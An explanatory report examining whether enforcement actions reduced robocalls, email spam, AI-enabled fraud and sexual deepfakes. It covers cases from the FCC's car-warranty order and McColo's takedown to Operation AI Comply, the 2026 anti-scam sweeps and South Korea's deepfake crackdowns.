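Robocalls kept falling until October 2025, when they reached their lowest level in several years, so the FCC's removals of companies may have prolonged an existing decline. But by the following July, call volume had returned to its level before the removals. One reason may be that the FCC removed companies over their paperwork, and some of them may have carried few calls of any kind. Others did carry illegal calls, such as Alliant Financial, which allegedly generated about 78 million calls about debt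 consolidation in four months.

Another possible reason is that removed providers can easily return. In November 2026, 49 attorneys general complained that bad actors could file in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database with no meaningful check on whether their information was true, and they urged the FCC to make it harder to enter or re-enter the database (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026)). Removal works much better as a structural measure if the same owner can't register again under another name.

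### The order that stopped the car-warranty calls

The sharpest fall in any kind of robocall came in the summer of 2022. An international network operating as Sumco Panama and under seven other names had been calling Americans about their car's "extended warranty". According to the FCC (2023), it made more than five billion calls to more than 500 million phone numbers in three months of 2021.

In July 2022, the FCC directed all US phone companies to stop carrying car-warranty robocalls. These calls then fell by 99 percent. The FCC has repeated this figure as its own result, but it came from RoboKiller, which makes a call-blocking app (Tech Newsday, *FCC slams hefty fine on Sumco Panama for Robocall violations*, 2022).

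The FCC proposed a fine five months later, in December 2022, and imposed it in August 2023. The $299,997,000 fine was the largest in the agency's history. Most of the publicity about punishment came after the calls had stopped. Disruption best explains the fall in calls, since the callers had lost their access to the network.

The 99 percent figure also covers only one sales pitch. At its 2021 pace, the network would have made 20 billion calls in a year, more than a third of all US robocalls by YouMail's count. Yet the yearly total stayed within its usual range of 50 to 55 billion. Either the network had already slowed before the order, or other callers largely replaced it. The order ended a very common scam, but there is no sign that it reduced total robocalls much over a whole year.

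### Fines that nobody paid

Two central figures in the car-warranty scheme, Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, were already banned from telemarketing for life when they ran it, according to Fierce Network's *FCC fines auto warranty robocallers nearly $300 million*. Cox had settled an earlier case in 2013 without paying any money or going to prison. Commsrisk, a website about crime in the phone industry, asked why anyone should expect him to pay $300 million ten years later.

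John Spiller is a Texan whose companies made billions of robocalls. The FCC proposed a $225 million fine in June 2020, and a court restricted his business in 2023. State attorneys general then accused him of evading the order by starting new companies under different names, and in 2025 they won a permanent ban from the telecom industry. Large announced penalties evidently failed to stop some of the biggest offenders, but Cox, Jones and Spiller are notorious because they carried on, so their cases can't show how many others obeyed.

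The FCC has had particular trouble collecting fines. It can impose one, but the Justice Department has to sue if the robocaller doesn't pay. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208 million in robocall fines it had issued since 2015. Jessica Rosenworcel, who announced the record fine against the car-warranty network as FCC chair in 2023, had pointed out as a commissioner in 2020 that the agency rarely collects such fines.

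The FTC has done better at collecting money. By July 2023, it had brought 167 cases against illegal robocallers and companies that ignored the Do Not Call list. Courts had ordered the defendants to pay more than $2 billion, and the FTC had collected more than $394 million of that, or about a fifth.

If a robocaller has only $500,000 that the government could find, and he thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a $300 million fine, his expected penalty is $50,000 rather than $30 million. Raising the fine to $600 million would not change that. Prison or the loss of phone service is a more credible threat to him.

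Robocallers can sometimes face prison, even if they operate abroad. In June 2025, investigators in India arrested the alleged leader of Royal Tiger, a group accused of cloning voices to impersonate government officials in calls to Americans and Canadians. The FCC had publicly named the group as a threat a year earlier, so phone companies at least knew whose traffic to distrust.

### The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

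The best-known AI robocall was investigated quickly, but the punishment was muddled. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording with AI. Investigators traced the calls to Lingo Telecom within about two weeks, and Kramer publicly admitted his role in February. Lingo, the company at the start of the call chain, had not done its checks. It signed the calls with an A grade although the displayed number didn't belong to the caller, so caller-ID authentication lent credibility to a deepfake.

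On February 8, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The law already required consent for most calls with artificial or recorded voices, so callers could no longer argue that a cloned voice was exempt because it sounded like a live person. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully.

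The penalties for those involved turned out very differently:

- The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing the caller ID. He said he would not pay.
- New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and he faced the possibility of decades in prison. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of all charges.
- Lingo agreed to pay the FCC $1 million and to check its customers and their right to use phone numbers more carefully.

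Kramer admitted he was behind the calls but testified that he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. Anyone who followed the case learned that investigators can find the maker of an AI robocall quickly, which should raise the perceived risk of making one. But they also learned that a confession and nationwide publicity may not lead to a conviction, which should lower that perceived risk.

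Lingo is the clearest example of changed behavior because it accepted obligations that apply to all its customers. A phone company needs other companies to carry its calls, so it has more reason to settle than a consultant who can refuse to pay.

Nobody has shown that the case or the ruling reduced AI robocalls. The data on complaints and call volume don't separate cloned voices from other recordings, and one call in one primary is no evidence of how many people considered copying it. The law could also change. In September 2026, the FCC was taking comments on a petition from the advocacy group Club for Growth to allow up to three political robocalls a month to a cellphone without prior consent, including calls with AI voices (Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*).

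### Prosecuting spammers

Email spam raised the same problems two decades earlier. The US CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, allowed unsolicited commercial email but required senders to use honest headers and subject lines, give a postal address and let people opt out. Serious violators could go to prison.

Prosecutors publicized their cases heavily. In April 2004, the Justice Department and the FTC announced the first criminal charges, against a group in the Detroit area that sold diet patches. In 2007, a jury convicted Jeffrey Goodin, who had tricked AOL customers into revealing their credit card details, and a judge sentenced him to almost six years in prison. That year, federal agents also arrested Robert Soloway, whom newspapers called the "Spam King", and a judge later sentenced him to nearly four years.

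In *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis* (2009), the criminologist Alex Kigerl tested whether the law had worked. He compared the amount of spam and its compliance with the law before and after 2004, using an archive of about two million spam messages from 1998 to 2008. He found no detectable reduction in spam and no general improvement in compliance.

The archive is not a random sample of the world's email, and spam crosses borders so easily that no country was unaffected by the law and could serve as a control group. Spam might have grown even faster without the law. The compliance results are harder to dismiss, because a spammer who feared enforcement could easily have added a postal address and an opt-out link. Ordinary companies probably did, but their newsletters seldom end up in a spam archive.

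The archive can't show whether spammers had heard of the prosecutions. Those who had may have seen little to gain from obeying the law if they were already sending through other people's computers to hide their identity. Including a real postal address, as the law required, would make them easier to find and could increase their risk of being punished for other violations.

### What happened when McColo went offline

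In November 2008, worldwide spam fell almost overnight by an estimated half to three quarters, but the police were not responsible. Brian Krebs, a reporter at the Washington Post, had sent evidence about McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, to the two firms that connected it to the internet. Both cut it off on November 11.

McColo hosted the servers that criminals used to control several large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers whose owners usually don't know their machines are sending spam. When those servers went offline, hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected but no longer received instructions.

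The spammers remained free and soon began to rebuild. McColo briefly regained a connection through another provider, long enough for the operators of the Rustock botnet to move to servers in Russia. Srizbi's operators had prepared for a shutdown by programming their bots to look for new orders at a changing list of web addresses. The security company FireEye worked out the list and registered the addresses first, but it gave up after about two weeks because of the cost. Srizbi's operators then registered some of the addresses and regained control of the bots.

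Spam had returned to its old level by late March 2009, according to Google's email security service, so the disconnection reduced it for about four months. The reduction after the 2022 seizures of websites selling online attacks lasted only about six weeks, perhaps because moving a botnet's control servers is harder than opening a website under a new domain. Neither recovery depended on offenders becoming less afraid of enforcement.

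### Following the money to a few banks

Spammers can replace servers, domains and hijacked computers, but they also have to get paid, and their margins are thin. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues took over part of a botnet in 2008 and redirected its advertisements to their own fake pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases without charging anyone. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million messages. A business like this needs extremely cheap sending and a reliable way to charge its few buyers.

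In their 2011 paper *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business most vulnerable to disruption. They collected spam for three months, followed the links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, placed more than 100 orders, and checked which banks processed the card payments. The shops used many different domain sellers and hosting companies, but three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for about 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

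A new domain costs a few dollars and takes minutes to set up, but a new merchant account, which lets a shop accept cards, takes days or weeks. It also requires paperwork, often a deposit and, most importantly, a bank that tolerates this kind of customer. Few banks did, so the researchers suggested that US card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks. This would have made most of the spam they studied unprofitable without anyone having to find the spammers.

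A partial test soon followed, when companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting began to make their own test purchases, identify the merchant's bank and complain to Visa or Mastercard. The card network could then press the bank to drop the merchant or risk fines. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues tracked this campaign by combining about two years of purchases with records of the complaints.

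Sustained complaints worked well. Sellers lost one merchant account after another. Some programs that sold pirated software closed, and others could not take card payments for long periods. Affiliates who earned commissions from these sales complained bitterly about Visa on forums. Occasional complaints were much less effective, because a seller with several accounts could switch to another one.

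The sellers adapted where they could by screening orders to keep out investigators, switching to new banks and trying other ways of taking payment. *Priceless* measured what happened to payments, so it doesn't prove that people received less spam. A shop that loses its bank can keep advertising for a while, and scams that demand gift cards or cryptocurrency don't need a merchant account.

### Where fear may have mattered

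One fall in spam does look partly like deterrence. In late September 2010, Spamit, a Russian program that paid spammers to advertise its online pharmacies, closed down and blamed the growing attention to its business. Spam worldwide soon fell by roughly a fifth. Russian police didn't announce an investigation of the man they believed to be in charge until late October, so he may have closed the program because he expected trouble. But many of the spammers who worked for it would have stopped sending its advertisements even if they felt perfectly safe, because it no longer paid them.

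It is easy to overestimate how much fear of enforcement reduced robocalls and spam, because one frightened person at the center of a trade can cause thousands of others to stop, at least until they find another employer. To credit general deterrence, researchers would need to see a drop in activity among people who still had working servers, phone lines and payment accounts but chose not to use them. The robocall and spam totals don't separate those people from people who could no longer operate.

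Car-warranty calls stopped before the record fine, most of the fall in complaints came before Operation Stop Scam Calls, and calls were already declining in 2025 when the attorneys general sent their first letters. McColo went offline without any charges against the spammers. Fear of the later punishment can't explain these declines, although earlier cases may have worried some people.

The length of each decline seems to have depended on what the offenders had to replace. McColo's customers needed about four months to restore spam to its previous volume, whereas shops selling pirated software struggled for as long as brand owners kept finding their new bank accounts. A permanent ban did not stop Cox, because he could still buy phone service from companies that didn't ask who he was.

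Those companies, and the banks behind the spam shops, had licenses, contracts and business partners to lose. When they dropped a customer to avoid a fine or keep their own access to a network, fear of punishment did reduce offending, though it affected the firms serving the offenders more than the offenders themselves.

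## Which sweeps have targeted AI scams and deceptive AI products?

The FTC's Operation AI Comply, in September 2024, is the best-known sweep aimed at AI, and it mostly targeted companies that made false claims about their products. The far larger anti-scam sweeps of 2026 probably caught many criminals who use AI, but officials' totals don't separate them from other scammers. Reported losses were still rising in 2025, the last full year with published FBI figures, but that was before the 2026 sweeps began.

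### The five cases of Operation AI Comply

The FTC did not need a new law for the sweep. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a false claim about AI can deceive customers in the same way as a false claim about a diet pill. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, said there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The FTC announced these cases:

| Company | What it sold | What the FTC alleged | Remedy in September 2024 |
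|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" subscription | It never tested whether its chatbot matched a human lawyer | $193,000, a warning to past subscribers, and no claims to replace professionals without evidence |
| Ascend Ecom | Online shops supposedly run with "cutting edge" AI | It took at least $25 million, and the promised income almost never came | A court halted the business and appointed a receiver |
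| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training for almost $2,000 and ready-made shops for up to $35,000 | It had no evidence that clients made $10,000 a month | A court halted the business and appointed a receiver |
| FBA Machine | Online shops with guaranteed income | It cost customers more than $15.9 million | A court halted the business and appointed a receiver |
| Rytr | A writing assistant that could generate customer reviews | It gave users the means to post fake reviews | A ban on selling services that write reviews |

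In every case except Rytr's, AI was part of the sales pitch. DoNotPay advertised that customers could "sue for assault without a lawyer". It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, but according to the FTC, this didn't work either.

The three online-shop schemes were old frauds newly marketed with claims about AI. FTC staff called them "oldies but not-so-goodies", as the law firm Reed Smith noted. FBA Machine had started in 2021 as Passive Scaling. Its owner renamed it in 2023, when customers were demanding refunds and suing, and began advertising "AI-powered" tools. If the sweep frightened such sellers, they could drop the word "AI" and keep selling worthless shops, so a fall in false AI claims would not prove that there was less fraud.

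A receiver is an outside manager who takes control of a company and its assets. Appointing one is a form of incapacitation, and it may matter more than a fine in this trade because sellers change names easily. Ascend's owners had used at least eight names since 2021.

DoNotPay paid $193,000 and stayed in business. A company in its position might consider that an acceptable cost of advertising, although the order exposes it to heavier penalties if it makes the same claims again.

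### Why the FTC reversed the Rytr case

The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive, and that flooding the market with fake reviews was unfair to shoppers and honest competitors. It did not accuse Rytr of lying to its own customers. A subscriber could type a few words and get a detailed review containing facts they had never supplied, which the FTC reasoned would almost certainly be false if the subscriber posted it. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

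The commissioners voted 5–0 for each of the other cases but split 3–2 over Rytr. Andrew Ferguson, who voted no, objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The commissioners disagreed mainly about how much honest use a review generator has. A satisfied customer could ask for a draft and correct the details, but wouldn't need thousands of reviews.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the new Trump administration told the FTC to review its investigations and existing orders, and to seek to change or cancel any orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order. It concluded that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

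This was the first FTC action to carry out the plan, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the FTC reopened the case on its own initiative, which it seems to have done only once or twice before in two decades.

The reversal probably weakened any deterrent effect of the Rytr case. A company that sells a general-purpose voice cloner or text generator now has less reason to fear FTC action over what its customers might do. It has also seen that new commissioners can undo an order. This matters because action against one tool maker can affect thousands of users, including many whom investigators would never find.

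### AI-washing cases after the sweep

The FTC continued to act against companies that made false or exaggerated claims about their AI. In April 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. In August, the FTC approved judgments of more than $20 million against Click Profit and its co-defendants, who had falsely claimed to use advanced AI. That month it also finalized an order against Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado paid nothing but must now have evidence for such claims.

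*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC started more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, more than twice the number it announced in the sweep. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied others with deceptive marketing materials, so it still holds some suppliers responsible for their customers' deception. Unlike Rytr, these vendors allegedly provided the false claims themselves.

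The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has pursued AI washing since 2024, starting with investment advisers that misrepresented how they used AI. Investors have also filed several class actions over AI washing against public companies this year. An executive who exaggerates a product's abilities could therefore face action from the FTC, the SEC and private lawyers, and the combined risk may be much higher than that from any one of them.

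The increase in FTC cases doesn't show whether the sweep deterred anyone. False claims may have become more common as more companies advertised AI, or the FTC may have searched harder. But continued enforcement should make the original announcement more credible, as Dilmé and Garrett's model implies.

News of the sweep reached companies with lawyers. Fleischaker, writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, advises clients to check their websites, sales presentations and earnings-call scripts for AI claims they can't support. Law firms earn money from such reviews, so they have an incentive to emphasize the danger, and it isn't clear how many clients changed their marketing. But such advice is a plausible way for a sweep to influence firms that the FTC never contacted, though it is unlikely to reach the operator of a fake investment site.

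### The American surge against scams in 2026

The large sweeps of 2026 mostly targeted crimes against the public, some of them committed with AI, rather than false advertising of AI products. On March 6, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, which directed the whole government to act against cybercrime and fraud. On November 24, the Justice Department (2026) announced what it called its largest-ever crackdown on scammers, covering over 400 cases against over 800 defendants since the order.

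The total combines new charges, extraditions, guilty verdicts and sentences, so some cases must have begun before March. Prosecutors in 85 federal districts took part, and other countries extradited 30 defendants, according to *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026). American agents also helped police in more than ten countries raid call centers and scam compounds, which are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online.

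The FBI's part of the effort is called Operation Blackout. It covers at least four investigations, according to Fox News, including one into the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar. By November, the FBI reported these results:

- It had seized nearly $17 billion, much of it probably bitcoin from a single case against Cambodia's Prince Group, which ProPakistani's *FBI Seizes Record $8 billion in Crypto in Global Scam Crackdown* (2026) describes.
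- It had dismantled more than 29 scam compounds, taken more than 14,000 digital devices and helped more than 2,200 trafficked workers return home.
- It had warned more than 11,000 Americans that scammers were targeting them, which it estimates prevented over $690 million in losses.

Most of this is disruption, or protection of victims, and neither depends on making scammers afraid.

### How many of the 400 cases involved AI?

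The published totals don't show how many of the cases involved AI. Officials grouped the schemes mainly by the story the scammers told or the people they targeted. Independent Voter News' *DOJ Announces Largest Fraud Crackdown in US History* (2026) lists cryptocurrency investment fraud, impersonation of officials, sextortion, sweepstakes and timeshare scams, and theft of military pay, all of which scammers can commit with or without AI.

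The cases that officials described in detail often relied on simpler tools than AI. Gang members in Georgia prisons allegedly used smuggled phones to tell strangers they had missed jury duty and had to pay a fine. A broker in Mexico sold the contact details of older Americans to dozens of scammers. In Tennessee, prosecutors charged two Florida men over calls that appeared to come from the victims' own banks. One of them allegedly ran M3, a service that he and others used to make tens of thousands of such calls (Newsroom America, *Two Florida Men Indicted in Memphis Vishing Scheme*, 2026). Spoofing a caller ID doesn't require AI. David Woodcock, who heads enforcement at the SEC, said the frauds were familiar even though the technology may be new.

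AI is probably more common in the cases against scam compounds. Security Boulevard's *FBI and International Agencies Shut Down Scam Centers, Arrest 276 People* (2026) describes compound operators using deepfake videos and other AI tools to appear legitimate, but only in general terms, without giving the number of defendants who used them. Prosecutors in the health care takedowns were more specific, alleging that AI was used to fake recordings of patients' consent.

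Complaint data allow a very rough estimate of how many of the 400 cases involved AI. In 2025, complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2 percent of internet crime complaints to the FBI and 4.3 percent of the reported losses. If similar shares applied to the 400 cases, about nine to 17 would involve AI. The true number could be much higher, because investigators with a suspect's computer can find AI use that the victims never noticed. Still, counting all 400 cases as enforcement against AI misuse would be a mistake.

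### International operations

INTERPOL coordinated Operation First Light across 97 countries and territories from January 15 to April 30, 2026. Police arrested 5,811 people and intercepted $293 million, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). The operation targeted "social engineering" scams, in which criminals exploit a person's trust to get money or information. Examples include romance fraud, investment fraud and fake emails from a company's boss. Criminals can use AI in all of these scams, but the arrest total doesn't show how often they did.

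Police used a system called I-GRIP to ask banks and other payment companies abroad to stop suspicious transfers. This can protect a victim's money even when police can't arrest the scammer. The money intercepted came to about $2,000 for each of the more than 142,000 victims identified, but victims of investment fraud often lose far more.

INTERPOL announced the results on July 9, ten weeks after the operation ended. Sherman advises the reverse, publicizing the start of an operation and hiding its end. The delay was reasonable because an early announcement could have prompted suspects to flee or move their money. But scammers who read the dates may have concluded that the most dangerous months were over.

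In April 2026, authorities in several countries also arrested at least 276 people at scam centers, and US prosecutors in San Diego charged alleged managers and recruiters (IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*). Adam Gordon, the US attorney there, tried to make scammers feel more at risk. "These scammers thought they were safe half a world away," he said, as quoted by RedState (2026), a conservative news site. Nobody has measured whether the remaining scammers felt less safe afterward.

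The October 2026 action against scammers in West Africa relied much more on private companies. *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) describes a "Joint Disruption Week" in London, which followed raids in Ghana in September. Police from several countries took part, as did companies such as Google, Microsoft, Coinbase and OpenAI. Authorities arrested 28 people in Ghana and Nigeria and identified 117 trafficking victims. Meta removed more than 3.7 million Facebook and Instagram accounts, groups and pages based in West Africa, most of which targeted people in the United States and Britain.

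Meta therefore removed about 130,000 accounts and pages for every arrest. The removals affected many scammers the police never identified, but may not have set those scammers back much. One person can run many accounts, some may have been inactive, and AI can generate new profiles and photos in minutes. Like the websites that sell online attacks, the scammers could probably recover quickly unless Meta made it harder to open new accounts.

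The sums were modest. In Ghana, police arrested 19 people over scams that had cost 89 victims $8.3 million, an average of about $93,000 each, according to ABC News' *Justice Department arrests 28 alleged scammers in Africa* (2026). It also reported that the Justice Department had frozen $11 million. According to Starks, however, investigators had only identified the $11 million as freezable, and a senior FBI official called this "the easy part" because agents still had to build a legal case for seizing the money.

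IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* describes a similar, earlier week in which US agencies worked with companies including Apple, Meta and SpaceX against scam centers in Southeast Asia. The FBI expects to repeat the exercise regularly but has not decided how often.

### Arrests of deepfake fraud rings

The clearest examples of arrests for AI-enabled fraud come from investigations of single gangs. In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced the arrest of 27 people accused of stealing about $46 million through fake romances. The group worked from an industrial building and recruited digital media graduates. Its members allegedly posed as attractive women online, used deepfakes to keep up the pretense on video calls, and persuaded men in several Asian countries to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform.

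In April 2025, Spanish police announced six arrests over an investment fraud that had taken 19 million euros from 208 people. The group had advertised with deepfakes of well-known people recommending the investments. Its members then allegedly contacted the victims again, posing as officials or lawyers who could recover the lost money for a fee.

In both cases, the gangs had premises, staff and bank transfers that investigators could trace. Deepfakes hid the gangs' faces from their victims but didn't conceal the rest of the business. If this is typical, AI fraud that needs a large organization may be easier to detect than people would expect from its technology. But these gangs were caught, so they may not be typical, and one person working alone with an AI agent would leave fewer such traces.

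### What happened to losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. AI-related complaints made up a small part of its 2025 total:

| Type of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $21,000 |
| Investment scams | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,000 |
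| Related to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 |

The totals come from PPC Land, and the investment losses come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The types overlap because a victim may report an investment scam that used AI.

AI-related complaints involved about twice the average loss. Investment scams, which are expensive for victims even without AI, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative. Only 7 percent of all investment-scam losses were linked to AI.

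Total reported losses rose by 26 percent in 2025. Among people aged 60 and older, they rose by about 60 percent, to $7.7 billion, according to AARP. Losses to cryptocurrency investment scams rose from $3.96 billion in 2023 to $5.8 billion in 2024 and more than $7.2 billion in 2025. Growth in these cryptocurrency losses slowed from 46 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but the 2026 surge hadn't started yet, so it can't explain the slowdown.

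The FTC collects its own reports, and the losses in them totaled $12.5 billion for 2024. RedState put Americans' scam losses in 2025 at a record $15.9 billion, which is probably the FTC's figure because it is well below the FBI's total. Adding the two agencies' figures would count some losses twice, because some victims report to both.

### Why the totals can't show whether the sweeps worked

Operation AI Comply is the only sweep described here that took place before 2025, and it targeted companies selling dubious products. It gave romance scammers in Myanmar little reason to worry, so the rise in losses in 2025 is hardly evidence that it failed. The FBI's figures for 2026 will be the first to cover the large anti-scam sweeps, but they will also be hard to interpret.

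FBI counts of AI scam complaints can rise even when a sweep reduces the number of victims. The FBI identifies AI from what victims write and from keywords in their complaints, according to a statement to The Register quoted by Shadow AI Watch. Suppose scammers use AI against 100,000 people and 10 percent of them mention it to the FBI, producing 10,000 complaints. The next year, a sweep cuts the number of victims to 80,000, but news coverage of the sweep has taught people about voice cloning, so 15 percent now mention AI. Complaints rise to 12,000, and the sweep appears to have made things worse.

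AI-related complaints would also rise if scammers replaced their old methods with AI. A gang that switches from written scripts to a chatbot may defraud the same number of people, but its victims may now be included in the AI count. If nearly every scammer eventually uses AI, the count will approach the total for all fraud and reflect the spread of the technology more than the effect of enforcement. The count could also understate AI fraud, because fewer victims will recognize cloned voices as the imitations improve.

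The sweeps also coincided with many other measures. On one day in April 2026, the Justice Department announced action against scam centers in Southeast Asia, including restraints on more than $700 million in cryptocurrency. The same day, the Treasury sanctioned a Cambodian senator, Kok An, and 28 people and organizations tied to his network, and the State Department offered rewards of up to $10 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ cracks down on Southeast Asian crypto scams that used forced labor*. During the surge, officials also helped take down more than 1.4 million fraudulent websites and accounts, and the FCC allowed prisons to jam smuggled phones. If losses fall in 2026, any of these measures, or better fraud checks at banks, could be responsible.

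There seems to be no published evaluation of whether any of these sweeps reduced offending, and it is probably too early to evaluate the 2026 operations. The closest available figure is the FBI's estimate of $690 million in prevented losses, but it concerns people whom agents warned and is not evidence that any scammer stopped out of fear. The same is true of the $562 million in such savings that the FBI had reported by April from Operation Level Up, a victim-warning program that began in 2024.

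Two years is long enough to evaluate Operation AI Comply. Researchers could use archived web pages to follow companies that sold ready-made online shops before September 2024. They could compare those that advertised AI with those that made similar promises without mentioning AI, and check whether the AI sellers closed, corrected their claims or only removed the term. For the West African operation, Meta could measure how quickly the people behind the 3.7 million accounts returned, but it would have to recognize them under new names.

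## What did crackdowns on sexual deepfakes achieve?

South Korean police recorded about a quarter fewer deepfake sex offenses in 2026 than in 2025, after two years of almost continuous and heavily publicized crackdowns. This is probably the best sign so far that announced enforcement can reduce one kind of AI misuse. But a Korean regulator received more deepfake sex videos over the same period, so it isn't clear that victims are better off. China and Europe have also run sweeps against AI-generated sexual material, but there seems to be no evidence on whether offenders stopped.

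### The Telegram scandal and three crackdowns

In August 2024, South Koreans learned of Telegram chat rooms whose members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. ABC News reported that unconfirmed lists of schools with victims spread online and that many girls and women deleted their photos from social media. President Yoon Suk Yeol told officials to "root out these digital sexual crimes". On August 28, police began a seven-month crackdown.

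The crackdowns also put pressure on Telegram. In early September, South Korean police opened their first investigation of the company, over possible charges of aiding and abetting the spread of deepfakes, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). French authorities had arrested Telegram's founder the month before. By October, the company was cooperating with the Korean police, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*.

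Lawmakers broadened the law as well, and police warned that people could be punished for merely possessing, buying or viewing a sexual deepfake. Since June 2025, police have also been able to go undercover in cases with adult victims, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026).

The first crackdown ended in March 2025 as announced, but police had already started a broader one against all online sex crimes, which ran from November 2024 to October 2025. A third followed from November 17, 2025 to October 31, 2026. The only pause was about two weeks in November 2025, which leaves almost no time in which to look for residual deterrence. Korea's experience is therefore closer to a lasting increase in enforcement than to the short bursts that Sherman studied.

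### Why arrests and reports went up

Police arrested 267 deepfake suspects between January and August 2024, according to 설 in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. They arrested 963 during the seven-month first crackdown, about four times as many per month. In the second crackdown, they booked 3,557 people for online sex crimes of all kinds, 48 percent more than a year earlier, The Korea Herald reported. Roughly 1,450 of these people were deepfake suspects, an estimate based on the number and share of teenagers among the deepfake suspects.

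The number of arrests depends on how many people offend, how many victims report the crime, how many cases the police solve and what the law covers. In Korea, at least three of these four probably changed within a few months. Police attributed the rise in arrests partly to the broader law and partly to AI tools that made deepfakes easier to produce.

Reports jumped from 1.85 a day before the crackdown to 12.66 a day in its first four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. Offending is unlikely to have risen sevenfold just as police announced they would pursue it. The number of victims known to schools also tripled, from 196 to 617, between August 27 and September 6. An education official attributed the increase to guidance on how to report and a change in victims' awareness, according to The Asia Business Daily's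 *Ministry of Education Reports 617 Victims of 'School Deepfake'*. Growth then slowed to a few new student victims a week. Many of the early reports were probably about images that already existed.

The rate of police reports fell almost as quickly as it had risen. The 2024 figures in the table come from The Asia Business Daily and The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). The later figures are daily averages based on police totals in 김's *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (2026).

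| Period | Deepfake cases per day |
|---|---|
| Before the crackdown, 2024 | 1.9 |
| September 7–13, 2024 | 17.6 |
| October 18–25, 2024 | 2.9 |
| January–October 2025 | 5.3 |
| January–October 2026 | 3.9 |

At the end of October 2024, police credited the slowdown to their arrests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. That conclusion was premature, because a backlog of old cases would produce the same peak and drop, and the average for 2025 was almost twice the late-October rate.

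### Did offending fall in 2026?

The later decline is more persuasive. Police counted 1,176 deepfake offenses from January to October 2026, down from 1,603 in the same months of 2025. They attributed the fall to tougher punishment and a government-wide response.

A second set of police figures also shows a fall of about a quarter, from 1,553 cases in the second crackdown to 1,168 in the third. The two sets must use different definitions, because the third crackdown covered more of the year than the ten-month count but recorded slightly fewer cases.

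Offending seems to have fallen, although less reporting by victims could also explain the drop in recorded deepfake cases. If offending had stayed the same, the share of offenses that reach the police would have had to fall by about a quarter, say from 40 to 30 percent. That is possible, since the scandal was no longer new. But cases of illegally filmed sexual material, another offense that victims often report, rose from 857 to 1,115 between the two crackdowns, so victims don't seem to have become less willing to go to the police. Police also recorded fewer deepfake cases despite starting about 243 percent more undercover investigations than the year before.

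It is much harder to say why, because the arrests, the broader law, Telegram's cooperation and lessons in schools all overlapped, and there is no comparable group of Koreans who were unaffected by them. The 2025 total may also have been unusually high because of the scandal.

Cases also remained well above their earlier level. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Agency*, police recorded 297 in the first seven months of 2024, or about 42 a month. The average for 2026 was 118 a month. Some of the increase must come from the broader law and greater willingness to report, but the crackdowns clearly haven't made the offense rare.

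### Fewer cases but more videos

The Korea Communications Standards Commission reviews illegal online content and asks platforms to remove it or internet providers to block it. It received 23,109 deepfake sex videos for review in 2024 and 15,808 in 2025. The first two crackdowns may have caused this drop, but the commission then received 17,378 videos in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 26,000, a new record.

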